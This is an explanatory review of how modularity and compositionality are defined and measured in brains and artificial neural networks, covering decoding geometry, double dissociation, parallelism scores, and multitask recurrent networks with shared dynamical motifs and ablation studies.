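# Modular and compositional representations in brains and artificial neural networks

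## What modular and compositional mean, and how they are measured

A modular system has parts that do separate jobs, so damage to one part leaves the work of the others intact. A compositional system reuses the same parts in different combinations, as a language reuses words in different sentences. Neuroscientists apply both terms to the brain, and machine-learning researchers apply them to artificial neural networks. These networks are programs made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs its task.

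Brains and artificial neural networks both have to respond to many combinations of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and each further feature doubles the number, so an animal that learned the right response to each combination separately would soon have too many to learn. If a brain or network has one part for each feature, and reuses that part wherever the feature appears, it has only about ten things to learn. Recordings from animals and from trained networks suggest that both benefit from some version of this reuse. How similar the two cases are, and whether they have the same causes, depends on what counts as a part and how one would find it.

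### Activity as a point in a space

Researchers can measure how often a neuron fires with an electrode placed next to it, and can read the output of every unit in an artificial network directly. Readings from two neurons or units at the same moment can be plotted as a point on a graph with two axes. Readings from 256 units give a point in a space with 256 axes, where distances, angles and straight lines work as they do in two dimensions. That point is the population activity. A subspace is a set of directions within the space, such as a line or a plane.

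In a toy example, a system is shown one item at a time. The item's shape s is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and its colour c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Cell 1 has activity s and cell 2 has activity c, where negative values mean less activity than at rest. When the two activities are plotted against each other, the four kinds of item lie at the corners of a square.

Researchers test whether population activity carries a variable such as shape by training a decoder, a classifier that predicts the variable from the activity. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the cells' activities and compares it with a threshold. In the picture, this is a straight boundary with triangles on one side and circles on the other, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary is the coding direction for shape. The restriction to straight boundaries matters because a neuron further along the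 pathway also sums weighted inputs, so it could plausibly use any variable that a linear decoder can extract. A sufficiently flexible decoder might instead do the hard part of the computation itself.

Many of the networks that neuroscientists study are recurrent, meaning that the units feed back on one another and the activity unfolds over time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a typical one with 256 units and the update rule

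h(t+1) = (1 − α)·h(t) + α·f(W_rec·h(t) + W_in·u(t) + b) + noise.

Here h is the population activity, u is the external input, W_rec holds the weights between units, W_in holds the weights from the input, b is a constant, and f is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the sum. With α = 0.2 and steps of 20 milliseconds, the units keep four fifths of their activity at each step and take the remaining fifth from the new value. Feedback between units lets activity persist after the input ends, which gives the network a memory. The feedback also means that an experimenter who wants to remove part of the activity has to do so at every step.

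### Modules made of cells and modules made of directions

The older notion of a module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features of modules that Fodor gave in 1983, including speed, automatic operation, innateness and a narrow subject matter. The most important was informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that reasoning was not.

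Work on neural activity has kept little of that list, mainly the idea that a module can break down on its own. The standard test for this is double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms function 1 but spares function 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. Both results are needed because a single dissociation may only show that function 1 is more fragile. In artificial networks, researchers instead ablate, or silence, chosen units or directions. Saha and colleagues score the result with an index equal to the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that difference is negative.

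In the toy system, silencing cell 1 lowers a shape decoder's accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance, and leaves colour accuracy at 100%. Silencing cell 2 does the opposite. The code is therefore modular by cell, with an index of 0.5, the highest possible when a guess is right half the time.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives cell 1 activity (s − c)/√2 and cell 2 activity (s + c)/√2. Cell 1 is now most active for blue triangles, least active for red circles, and at rest for the other two kinds of item, so neither "shape cell" nor "colour cell" describes it. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) drew attention to it in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, where single neurons respond to mixtures of aspects of a task. It is common elsewhere too.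 In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, while people played a pursuit game. They found neurons with mixed responses to the positions of the player, prey and predator and to the direction of gaze.

Silencing cell 1 in the rotated code leaves two of the four kinds of item readable from cell 2, which is at rest for the other two. Accuracy falls to 75% for both shape and colour, so the index is zero and the single-cell test detects no modules. The modules are now directions that each involve both cells. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so the four items still lie at the corners of a square. The sum of the two cells' activities still depends only on shape, and the difference only on colour. If an experimenter removes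 the sum direction by subtracting each point's component along it, accuracy falls to 50% for shape but stays at 100% for colour, and the index returns to 0.5.

A still looser requirement allows any linear map, not only rotations. Suppose the coding directions for shape and colour are 60 degrees apart, so that the four items form a parallelogram instead of a square. No rotation can put shape on one axis and colour on the other, because rotations preserve angles, but a linear map that stretches and shears can. Some linear map can do this for any two distinct directions, however close, so the map needs a limit. The usual limit is a bound on its condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch it applies in any direction to the smallest. For two coding directions of equal strength, separation takes a condition number of about 1.7 if they are 60 degrees apart, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree.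 A map with a condition number of 115 would greatly magnify small amounts of noise, so it would be hard to justify calling its output two modules.

Saha and colleagues turn these three possibilities into a formal hierarchy. They multiply the population activity by a matrix Q and divide the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. At the unit level, Q may only reorder the units. At the orthogonal level it may rotate the space, and at the linear level it may also stretch and shear the space within a bound. Each level includes the one before, since reordering the axes is a special case of rotating them, so it is useful to ask at which level the separation first appears. In several kinds of network, they often find separation between directions when there is none between units.

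At the linear level, the map is so flexible that it might create the modules it is supposed to find. Saha and colleagues checked this on recurrent networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. Fitted maps gave an average index of 0.26, against 0.001 for random maps with exactly the same stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled labels. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category, since the two are inseparable. These are good controls, but the bound was sometimes loose, and a few of the fitted maps in image networks reached condition numbers around 10,000.

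In the same networks, the single direction that best tracked the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of its variance, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent. A decoder can show that a system contains information, but showing that the system uses it requires an intervention.

### Whether a code carries over

While double dissociation shows which functions are lost after damage, much of the work on brains tests whether the code for a variable stays the same when everything else changes. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measures that most later studies use.

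Bernardi and colleagues' central measure is cross-condition generalisation. In ordinary decoding, researchers train a decoder on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they test it on conditions left out of training. In the rotated toy code, a shape decoder trained only on red triangles at (0, √2) and red circles at (−√2, 0) learns the rule "triangle if the sum of the two activities is positive". The same rule correctly classifies blue triangles at (√2, 0) and blue circles at (0, −√2). Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" when a decoder for it generalises in this way better than chance.

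The two kinds of test can give very different results. Bernardi and colleagues recorded from monkeys that saw four pictures under two sets of rules, with no signal when the rules changed. In the second or so after a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the current rules from activity in one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy. Cross-condition generalisation for the same variable, in the same area and period, was at chance. The area carried information about the rules, but each combination of picture and rules had its own pattern of activity.

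The parallelism score measures the same property using angles. In each context, an arrow runs from the average activity for one value of the variable to the average for the other, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. In the toy system, one arrow runs from red circles to red triangles and the other from blue circles to blue triangles. They are parallel, so the score is 1.

Add a cell 3 to the original, unrotated code, with activity g·s·c. This cell responds to the conjunction of shape and colour: it is above rest for red triangles and blue circles and below rest for the other two. The arrow for red items is now (2, 0, 2g) and the arrow for blue items is (2, 0, −2g). Their dot product is 4 − 4g² and each has squared length 4 + 4g², so the parallelism score for shape is (1 − g²)/(1 + g²). It equals 0.6 at g = 0.5 and falls to 0 at g = 1, where the two arrows are at right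 angles. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the general form (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the strength of the shape-colour interaction divided by the strength of shape alone; in the toy system ν is g². Above g = 1 the score turns negative, and a decoder trained on red items gets blue ones systematically wrong. (The version of Bernardi and colleagues would stop at 0 there, because they try every way of pairing the conditions and keep the best.)

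When neurons are noisy, a decoder makes more errors if the parallelism score is lower. Yang and colleagues show that a shape decoder trained on red items and tested on blue ones has an error rate of approximately Φ(−d·α/2σ), where α is the parallelism score, d is the distance between the representations of blue triangles and blue circles, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the decoder's direction, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

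Why would a brain or a network put up with conjunction cells at all? The answer lies in dimensionality, the number of independent directions that the activity uses. On a flat square, no straight boundary puts red triangles and blue circles on one side and blue triangles and red circles on the other. Logicians call this grouping exclusive-or, and a decoder that has only cells 1 and 2 to work with cannot read it. Cell 3 lifts the two groups to different heights, so a linear decoder can separate them. For noise with σ = 0.5 in every cell, the toy system behaves as follows:

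| Strength g of cell 3 | Parallelism score for shape | Errors on blue items after training on red | Errors on the exclusive-or grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | not separable |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9% | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |

Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of richness as shattering dimensionality, which is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all ways of splitting the conditions into two equal halves. Four conditions allow 3 such splits and eight allow 35. High shattering dimensionality lets a system link almost any response to almost any set of conditions, while high cross-condition generalisation lets it extend what it has learned to new conditions. There is a trade-off between the two, but the middle row of the table suggests that a moderate distortion of the square raises shattering dimensionality considerably and lowers cross-condition generalisation only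 slightly. Shattering dimensionality also differs from the number of directions with large variance, because activity can lie close to a plane and still permit nearly every split if the noise off the plane is small enough.

A decoder may fail to generalise even when the parallelism score is high, and Bernardi and colleagues list the ways this can happen. In the slanted code, for example, the two shape arrows are exactly parallel, so the score is 1 whatever the angle between the shape and colour directions. But a change of colour also shifts every item along the shape direction. When the two directions are less than 60 degrees apart, this shift carries blue triangles across the boundary that the decoder drew between red triangles and red circles, and the decoder labels every blue item a circle. The formula of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because they first recentre the blue items,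 which a brain may or may not be able to do. A study that reports only the parallelism score therefore does not show whether a fixed readout would work.

These measures can be applied to artificial networks as well as brains. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 showed an odd or even number, and whether that number was larger than 4. Using activity in the last layer before the output, a decoder could distinguish the two groups almost perfectly for all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four. But the decoder generalized to digits it had not been trained on only for the two divisions that the network had to report.

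### Reuse of parts and rules for combining them

In linguistics and philosophy, compositionality is primarily the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) gives this standard definition and stresses that its content depends heavily on the surrounding theory. The principle alone excludes very little, because if any combining function is allowed, even a long list of special cases satisfies it. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) addresses this by treating compositionality as a matter of degree. A representation is more compositional if it can express more while remaining a simple function of its parts.

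For neural activity, the simplest such function is a sum. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) defines a compositional representation as a combination, commonly a weighted sum, of one pattern for each part. The toy code with two cells fits this definition exactly. Its activity is s times a shape pattern plus c times a colour pattern, and the shape pattern is the same in red and blue items. This is compositionality in the weak sense, in which the system reuses its parts. Cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score measure it, and g determines how far the toy system departs from it.

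However, adding patterns together can lose information about how the parts are combined. If the toy system is shown a red triangle and a blue circle together, the sum of the two patterns is (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). A blue triangle with a red circle gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1), which is also (0, 0), so the sum doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" pose the same problem because they contain the same words. In the strong sense, a compositional system combines parts by rules that take account of their roles, so that the same part can fill different roles and the whole preserves which one it fills. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reviews a well-known argument that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based on this ability. They argued that anyone who can understand one thought can understand others related to it in structure.

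Cell 3 happens to resolve the ambiguity in the toy system, since its activity sums to 2g for one display and −2g for the other. But this solution dedicates a cell to a particular conjunction, and the number of possible conjunctions grows quickly. A more general solution goes back to Paul Smolensky's tensor products of 1990, which *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) places at the start of a long line of attempts to give networks separate codes for roles and their fillers. Each filler (dog, man) and each role (the one who bites, the one bitten) has its own pattern. Multiplying every entry of a filler's pattern by every entry of its role's pattern gives a grid of numbers, and the grids are added together to represent the whole sentence. If the role patterns are at right angles and of length 1, multiplying the total by one of them returns the filler of that role, so the system can recover who did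 the biting. Smolensky's scheme shows that a network could hold such a code but doesn't address how a network might learn one.

Evidence for role-based codes in the brain is weaker than evidence for reuse. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) re-examined two brain regions that an earlier study had linked to the agent of a sentence (the one who acts) and the patient (the one acted upon). In both regions, models that summed patterns for several parts of the sentence identified the patient better than models that used a pattern for only one part. This counts against separate patches of cortex for the two roles and fits a superposition of role-filler pairs, but the evidence that the patterns were specific to roles at all was equivocal.

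Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, similarly distinguish reuse from composition in problem-solving. An agent reuses a stored skill when it replays it in a familiar situation. Composition, as they define it, also requires a grammar, a set of learned rules for selecting, ordering and repeating basic operations. They cite the parallel geometry in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus as proof that brains solve problems by recombining structured parts. The geometry is not enough to show this, since the two-cell toy code has a perfect parallelism score but no grammar.

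The labels vary between fields. According to *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026), linguists call composition "strong" when the meaning of a phrase depends only on its immediate parts, and "weak" when wider structure may also matter. This is different from the distinction between reuse and rules.

Modular and compositional also mean different things, although definitions often tie them together. *Break It Down* (2023), for instance, counts a system as compositional if it implements discrete functions with some degree of modularity. A network with a separate group of units for each of twenty tasks would pass every test of double dissociation but reuse nothing across tasks. The slanted code reuses the same shape pattern in every colour, yet it has no separate modules at the level of cells or of rotations.

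### Three grades of resemblance

Calling a brain and a network alike can mean that the same description fits both. For example, they may have similar parallelism scores, or both may show mixed selectivity in single cells and separate directions in population activity. The monkeys and the digit network studied by Bernardi and colleagues are alike in this way. Such a match is informative but easy to find, because many different systems share a geometry, and that geometry may have been present in the inputs before learning.

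A stronger claim is that the same cause produced the structure in both brains and networks. Possible causes include the demands of the tasks, the need to save energy or wiring, and the way learning proceeds. To support this claim, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see the structure change with it. This is easy in a network, where they can train a hundred copies under different conditions, but slow and only partly possible in an animal.

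One can also claim that both systems respond alike to the same intervention, so that removing the corresponding cells or directions disrupts the same abilities and leaves the same others intact. This claim concerns what the structure does now, which is partly independent of where it came from. Two systems with quite different histories may lose the same abilities, and a shared history doesn't guarantee that they will, because one system may since have come to rely on something else.

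## Artificial networks trained on many tasks

Until recently, neuroscientists trained most artificial networks on only one task, which gave the networks little opportunity to reuse what they had learned. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and four co-authors trained a single recurrent network on 20 laboratory tasks, and later studies have built on their design.

### One network and a rule for each task

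The network has three kinds of input. While a fixation input is on, the network must withhold its response, much as a monkey in the laboratory must keep looking at a central point. Stimulus inputs give directions around a circle, in two separate channels that represent two kinds of sensory information. A rule input identifies the task using one line per task, with only the current task's line on. Every pair of rule lines is equally similar, so the rule input does not indicate that some tasks are related.

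The tasks are simple versions of ones that monkeys perform. In a "pro" task the correct response is in the direction of the stimulus, and in an "anti" task it is in the opposite direction. In some versions the network must respond immediately, while in others the stimulus disappears and the network must respond from memory. In decision tasks, the network must respond toward the stronger of two stimuli, and is sometimes instructed to ignore one channel. In matching tasks, it must compare two stimuli shown one after the other. During training, the tasks come in random order and an algorithm adjusts all the weights to bring the output closer to the correct one.

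The 2019 study introduced a measure called task variance to find out what each unit does. For each task, the researchers ran the trained network without noise on the different stimuli and computed how much each unit's activity varied across them. A unit that barely varies carries little information about the stimulus in that task. Each of the 256 units therefore has a profile of 20 numbers, one per task. A clustering algorithm that groups units with similar profiles found about a dozen clusters in the network the researchers examined most closely.

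The researchers then silenced the clusters one at a time. They found that one cluster was specialised for the anti tasks, and two others for decisions about stimuli in channel 1 and channel 2. Another cluster was active in decisions between stimuli, whether the stimuli were simultaneous or separated by a delay. The clusters therefore corresponded more to operations shared by several tasks than to individual tasks.

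In two of the decision tasks, for example, stimuli appear in both channels, but the network must use only channel 1 in one task and only channel 2 in the other. The network had a separate group of units for each task and a third group that both tasks used. Silencing the channel 1 group ruined the channel 1 task but left the other decision tasks intact, whereas silencing the shared group impaired all of them. The weights fit this division, because the two task-specific groups inhibit each other, both excite the shared group, and the rule input for one task inhibits the group specific to the other.

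### Fixed points and attractors

Knowing which units a task needs doesn't explain what the units compute together. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, took up this problem with the tools of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time. Their network follows the equations

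τ · dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec·h + W_in·u + b + ξ)

z = W_out·h + b_out

where h is the population activity, u the input, ξ noise and z the output. The constant τ sets how quickly activity decays without further drive. In most of their networks σ is the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. In small time steps, the first equation becomes the update rule given earlier, apart from the place where the noise enters.

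A fixed point is a state that the equation leaves unchanged. With the noise off and the input held constant, it satisfies h* = σ(W_rec·h* + W_in·u + b). A network of one unit illustrates how states near a fixed point behave. Its update is h → 0.8h + 0.2wh, where w is the strength of the unit's feedback onto itself. Zero is a fixed point, and each step multiplies the activity by 0.8 + 0.2w. Without feedback, the multiplier is 0.8 and activity falls by half in about three steps. At w = 1, the multiplier is 1 and the unit holds any value indefinitely. At w = 1.5, the multiplier is 1.1 and any nonzero activity grows.

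A larger network has many such multipliers near each fixed point (the eigenvalues of the linearised update), for different directions in the space of population activity. If all are below 1, nearby states move towards the fixed point from every side, and it is a point attractor, which can store one of a few discrete options. If at least one is above 1 and the others are below, the fixed point is a saddle. It pushes states to one side or the other, which is useful for a decision. A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points. A state near the loop moves back to it, but a state on the loop stays where it is, so its position can store any angle from 0 to 360 degrees.

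Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for such a set of fixed points and the dynamics around it. They searched for the points numerically and also counted as fixed any points where the state moves very slowly. The rings they found are therefore approximate, but they can hold a memory for the second or two it has to last.

Inputs are constant within each period of a trial, and the fixed points change when the inputs do, so each period has its own set of fixed points. Researchers can therefore examine whether two tasks, or two periods of the same task, use the same motif.

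### A ring that two tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues started with a network trained only on the memory-pro task. At the start of a trial, only the rule and fixation inputs are on, and the network's state settles at a fixed point in the middle of a ring. The stimulus then pushes the state away from the centre in a direction that depends on the stimulus. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves to the nearest part of the ring and stays there. The inputs are now the same as at the start of the trial, so the fixed points are also the same. The state ends up on the ring instead of in the centre only because it began this period from a different position.

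While the fixation input is on, the ring is orthogonal to the output weights, so it has no effect on the output. When the fixation input turns off, a ring with a component along the output weights appears, and the network responds in the remembered direction.

The researchers tested whether these were two separate rings or one ring that had rotated. They gave the network inputs it had not received in training, (1 − α)·u_memory + α·u_response, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, searching for the fixed points again at each step. If the rings were separate, one should disappear and the other appear at some value of α, a change called a bifurcation. Instead, there was a ring at every step, and it rotated smoothly from one position to the other.

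They next trained a network on both memory-pro and memory-anti. This time they blended the two rule inputs and found fixed points that persisted from one task to the other in every period. The tasks diverge during the stimulus period, when each stimulus produces two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule shifts the unstable point slightly, so the state moves to one side in the pro task and to the other in the anti task. Both tasks then use the same ring, where the state's position corresponds to the response direction. By the start of the memory period, the network only has to remember a direction in the anti task, as it does in the pro task.

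Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the test is asymmetric. A smooth path from one motif to another is good evidence that they are the same, especially if the location and local dynamics of the fixed points hardly change. A bifurcation is weaker evidence that they differ, because a less direct path between the two inputs might have avoided it. There may also be hundreds of fixed points to follow, so in the larger task set the researchers usually tracked only the one closest to the network's state at the end of the period, assuming that it was the one that mattered.

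*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) applies a similar blend of memory and response inputs to a network trained on 15 tasks. The transition between the two kinds of dynamics varied across tasks, so the smooth rotation in the single-task network may not be typical.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether networks share motifs only because a small, noisy network has no room for a second ring. They trained networks that were nearly ten times larger, with no noise in the inputs or the units. To their surprise, these networks also shared motifs, so a shortage of units is not the reason for sharing. The arrangement of the fixed points did vary between networks.

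Some form of economy may still play a role. The study's usual training procedure penalised large weights and high activity, so a second ring would increase the penalty even in a network with plenty of spare units. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) belongs to a line of work that uses much stronger penalties of this kind. Driscoll and colleagues think the main reason for the sharing is that the tasks have subtasks in common, which leaves open how much of the structure comes from the experimenters' choice of tasks. They also suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, may contribute. This would fit the simplicity bias described in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025).

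### Fifteen tasks and what ablation breaks

Driscoll and colleagues used 15 of the 20 tasks in the full experiment, because their simplified stimulus inputs ruled out the other five. They also computed each unit's variance separately for each period of each task. A unit that matters only when the network responds stands out in the response period, but would look moderately involved if its variance were computed over the whole task.

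The periods fell into groups with similar computations. Response periods, for example, split into those in which the stimulus arrives during the period and those in which the network responds from memory. The researchers trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings and found similar groupings throughout. Trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones, so the groupings did not come from the inputs or the architecture alone.

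Fixed points explained the groups mechanically. Several tasks that require remembering a direction shared a ring attractor. Two category tasks, which depend only on which half of the circle a stimulus is in, instead shared a pair of point attractors, so the network retained the category but not the exact direction. These tasks also shared an unstable fixed point that pushed the state away from the boundary between the two halves.

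Other tasks shared little. The researchers compared an anti task that requires a delayed response with a pro task that requires an immediate one. In the stimulus period, the two tasks used mostly separate subspaces, and the relevant fixed point moved abruptly as the rule changed. The immediate anti task and two of the matching tasks each had at least one period that resembled no period of any other task. Because the amount of sharing varies between pairs of tasks, it can't be explained simply by the tasks being in the same network.

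Tasks that shared a motif also began the stimulus period from nearby states. The rule input selects a task partly by moving the population activity to a particular region before the stimulus arrives, and the dynamics in that region determine how the stimulus affects the activity.

Driscoll and colleagues then silenced clusters of units for entire trials and measured the effects on performance and fixed points. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points hardly moved while the stimulus was on, but the ring failed to rotate into the directions that drive the output when it was time to respond. The network could therefore form a memory but not use it to respond. Silencing a different cluster disrupted the anti tasks and barely changed the fixed points of the pro tasks.

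Some of the ablations form double dissociations. Units for channel 1 were necessary for decisions about stimuli in that channel but not in channel 2, and the reverse held for units for channel 2. Memory for categories and memory for directions dissociated in the same way. Each module performs an operation that several tasks depend on, so the network is modular and also reuses its modules. However, all of the detailed examples come from one network of 128 units. The boundaries between clusters were also somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together to disrupt each kind of memory.

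*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) calculates how a network responds to small nudges, which are a less drastic intervention than silencing a whole cluster. This can reveal connections that don't show up in normal activity. For example, suppose two units have the updates x → ax + cy and y → by. If y starts at zero, it stays there, so the activity is the same for every value of c. But a nudge to y reaches x only when c is not zero.

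Hazelden mapped how perturbing a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks at each moment affected it at later moments, and compared these maps across tasks. The similarity between maps could be used to distinguish task periods that share a known motif from those that don't, with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That number overstates the agreement. When Hazelden shuffled the task labels but kept them within the same kind of period, the score was still 0.81, so most of the distance from chance comes from similarities within each kind of period, such as memory periods resembling one another whatever the task. A version of the simpler task-variance measure also did slightly better, at 0.94. Hazelden's maps support the idea of reuse with a different kind of measurement, but they aren't a sharper test of it. They complicate the idea in category memory, because the network's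 responses to pushes in the two category tasks can have nearly the same range of strengths but substantially different directions.

The maps also show that training creates the long-lasting pathways required for memory. In the untrained network, about 0.05% of the response energy was long-range, meaning it reached much later moments. After training, this share was 35% in the memory-pro task but less than 2% in the version that requires an immediate response.

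### New tasks through a single input

If a network already has the parts for a new task, it should be able to learn the task without changing those parts. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except memory-anti, then trained them on memory-anti with all weights frozen except those from its rule input. The networks learned the task quickly, even though this leaves only 256 of about 72,000 weights adjustable in a 256-unit network.

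A comparison of different histories shows which earlier tasks helped. The researchers trained five networks in each of these conditions before teaching them memory-anti:

| Earlier training | Relevant motifs available | Learning of memory-anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti and memory | Fast |
| Delayed anti and memory-pro | Anti and memory | About as fast |
| Delayed pro and memory-pro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
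| None | None | Very slow or unsuccessful |

The second row is the most informative, because two well-chosen tasks worked as well as fourteen. Networks in the third row had to learn to reverse the direction of the stimulus. The new rule input eventually produced a separate fixed point for this, but the networks still used the old ring to store the result.

Tasks with unusual motifs gained less from earlier training. For the two matching tasks with unique periods, adjusting only the rule input gave worse final performance than training a whole network from scratch. The immediate anti task was an exception because it was easy to learn by either method. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) applies the finding in the design of a model that has separate modules from the start and solves new tasks by searching for a suitable combination of them.

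Sometimes no further training is necessary. The 2019 study gave networks the anti rule, plus the rule for remembering a pro response, minus the rule for an ordinary pro response. The subtraction should leave something like "remember", and the networks performed the memory version of the anti task well. The same arithmetic worked for decisions with a delay but failed for the matching tasks. Driscoll and colleagues say it is unexplained why adding inputs should combine motifs. This kind of composition is also limited, because a sum of rules has no order.

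### Does modularity depend on the activation function?

In the 2019 study, the researchers trained 256 networks with different settings, and the number of clusters depended most on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. With softplus or a similar function that is zero for negative inputs, more than 80% of the networks had more than five clusters. With tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, or a version of tanh cut off at zero, about 80% had only two, the minimum the algorithm allowed. If modules depend this much on a technical choice, they are probably not a general consequence of learning many tasks.

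Driscoll and colleagues replied that tanh networks do have modules, but that these don't line up with single units. Suppose two motifs interfere unless their activity patterns a and b are at right angles, meaning that a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0. If activity can't be negative, the sum is zero only when every product is zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. Tanh activity can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both units are active in both. Softplus activity never quite reaches zero, but a penalty on activity keeps it low in units that aren't needed, so the argument holds approximately.

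In support of this, they found that task periods were correlated in much the same way in tanh networks as in the others. However, the argument does not explain why the 2019 study found few clusters with the cut-off version of tanh, which is never negative. Driscoll and colleagues also used that function and report sparse, specialised activity for non-negative functions generally, so the result probably also depends on other details of training and on how one counts clusters.

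Saha and colleagues tested directly whether the hidden modules do separate work, which correlations cannot show. They trained networks with either softplus or tanh activations on 11 of the original tasks until accuracy was above 95% on each, then tried to separate two tasks with nothing obvious in common: responding away from a single stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

Saha and colleagues' first analysis of the units was consistent with the 2019 result. They compared each unit's variance in the two tasks, V_A and V_B, using the ratio (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B), which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. They counted a unit as specialised if its ratio was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this criterion, 74% of units in the softplus network were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

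They next ablated the units or directions assigned to each task at every time step and computed the dissociation index described earlier:

D = max[0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own part is ablated, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when the other task's part is ablated. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are 0.60 and 0.50, and c₁ and c₂ are 0.10 and 0.15, then D = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. D uses the smaller s and the larger c so that a very selective ablation of one part cannot make up for an unselective ablation of the other.

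| Activation function | Separate units | After a rotation | After a bounded linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the units most specialised for one task impaired the other so much that the index was zero. A more thorough search for the best assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. But a rotation revealed a substantial double dissociation, as Driscoll and colleagues had predicted. The separation was still less clean than with softplus, so the activation function seems to affect both how well the two tasks separate and whether the separation follows the boundaries between units.

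Tanh networks also differ from one another. In the networks that Saha and colleagues trained to judge either motion or colour, rotations gave an index near zero however many directions the researchers allotted to each judgement. Only maps that could also stretch and shear the space gave a higher index, which levelled off at around 15 to 20 directions per judgement. The codes for the two judgements are more closely entangled in these networks, perhaps because the judgements have the same form and lead to the same pair of responses.

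### Could the method find separation too easily?

A rotation of a 256-dimensional space has 32,640 adjustable parameters, and a general linear map has 65,536. Saha and colleagues fitted these maps to separate the tasks, so the maps' flexibility alone might produce some apparent success.

The fitting procedure searched for one set of directions from which a linear readout could produce the correct output for task A, and another set that did the same for task B. It was not trained directly on the effects of ablation, which the researchers measured afterwards in the running network on 500 new trials per task. But every 100 rounds of fitting, the procedure estimated how well the current map would dissociate the tasks, and at the end it kept the version with the best estimate. This favoured maps that scored well on something close to the final measure, so the fitting and the ablation test were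 not completely independent.

The best evidence against a methodological artefact comes from pairs of tasks that should be inseparable. Choosing the stronger of two stimuli is part of two other tasks, one that adds a delay between the stimuli and one that adds a distracting second channel. Saha and colleagues used the same kinds of linear map and picked the most favourable settings for each pair, but the index reached at most about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. If the method could produce apparent modules for any pair of tasks, these values should have been higher. Low values are also expected if the networks reuse parts across tasks, because two tasks that depend on the same parts cannot be disrupted independently.

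However, among recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues ran the random-map and shuffled-label controls described earlier only on those that judge motion or colour, so there is no estimate of the index that a random map of equal flexibility would give for the multitask networks. That index would probably be close to zero, as in the other networks, but the comparison would make the values of 0.37 and 0.47 more secure.

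The fitting procedure also does not always find the best map, so a low index may partly reflect a failed search. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map should score at least as high as the best rotation. In the softplus network, however, the fitted linear map scored slightly lower (0.70) than the fitted rotation (0.73).

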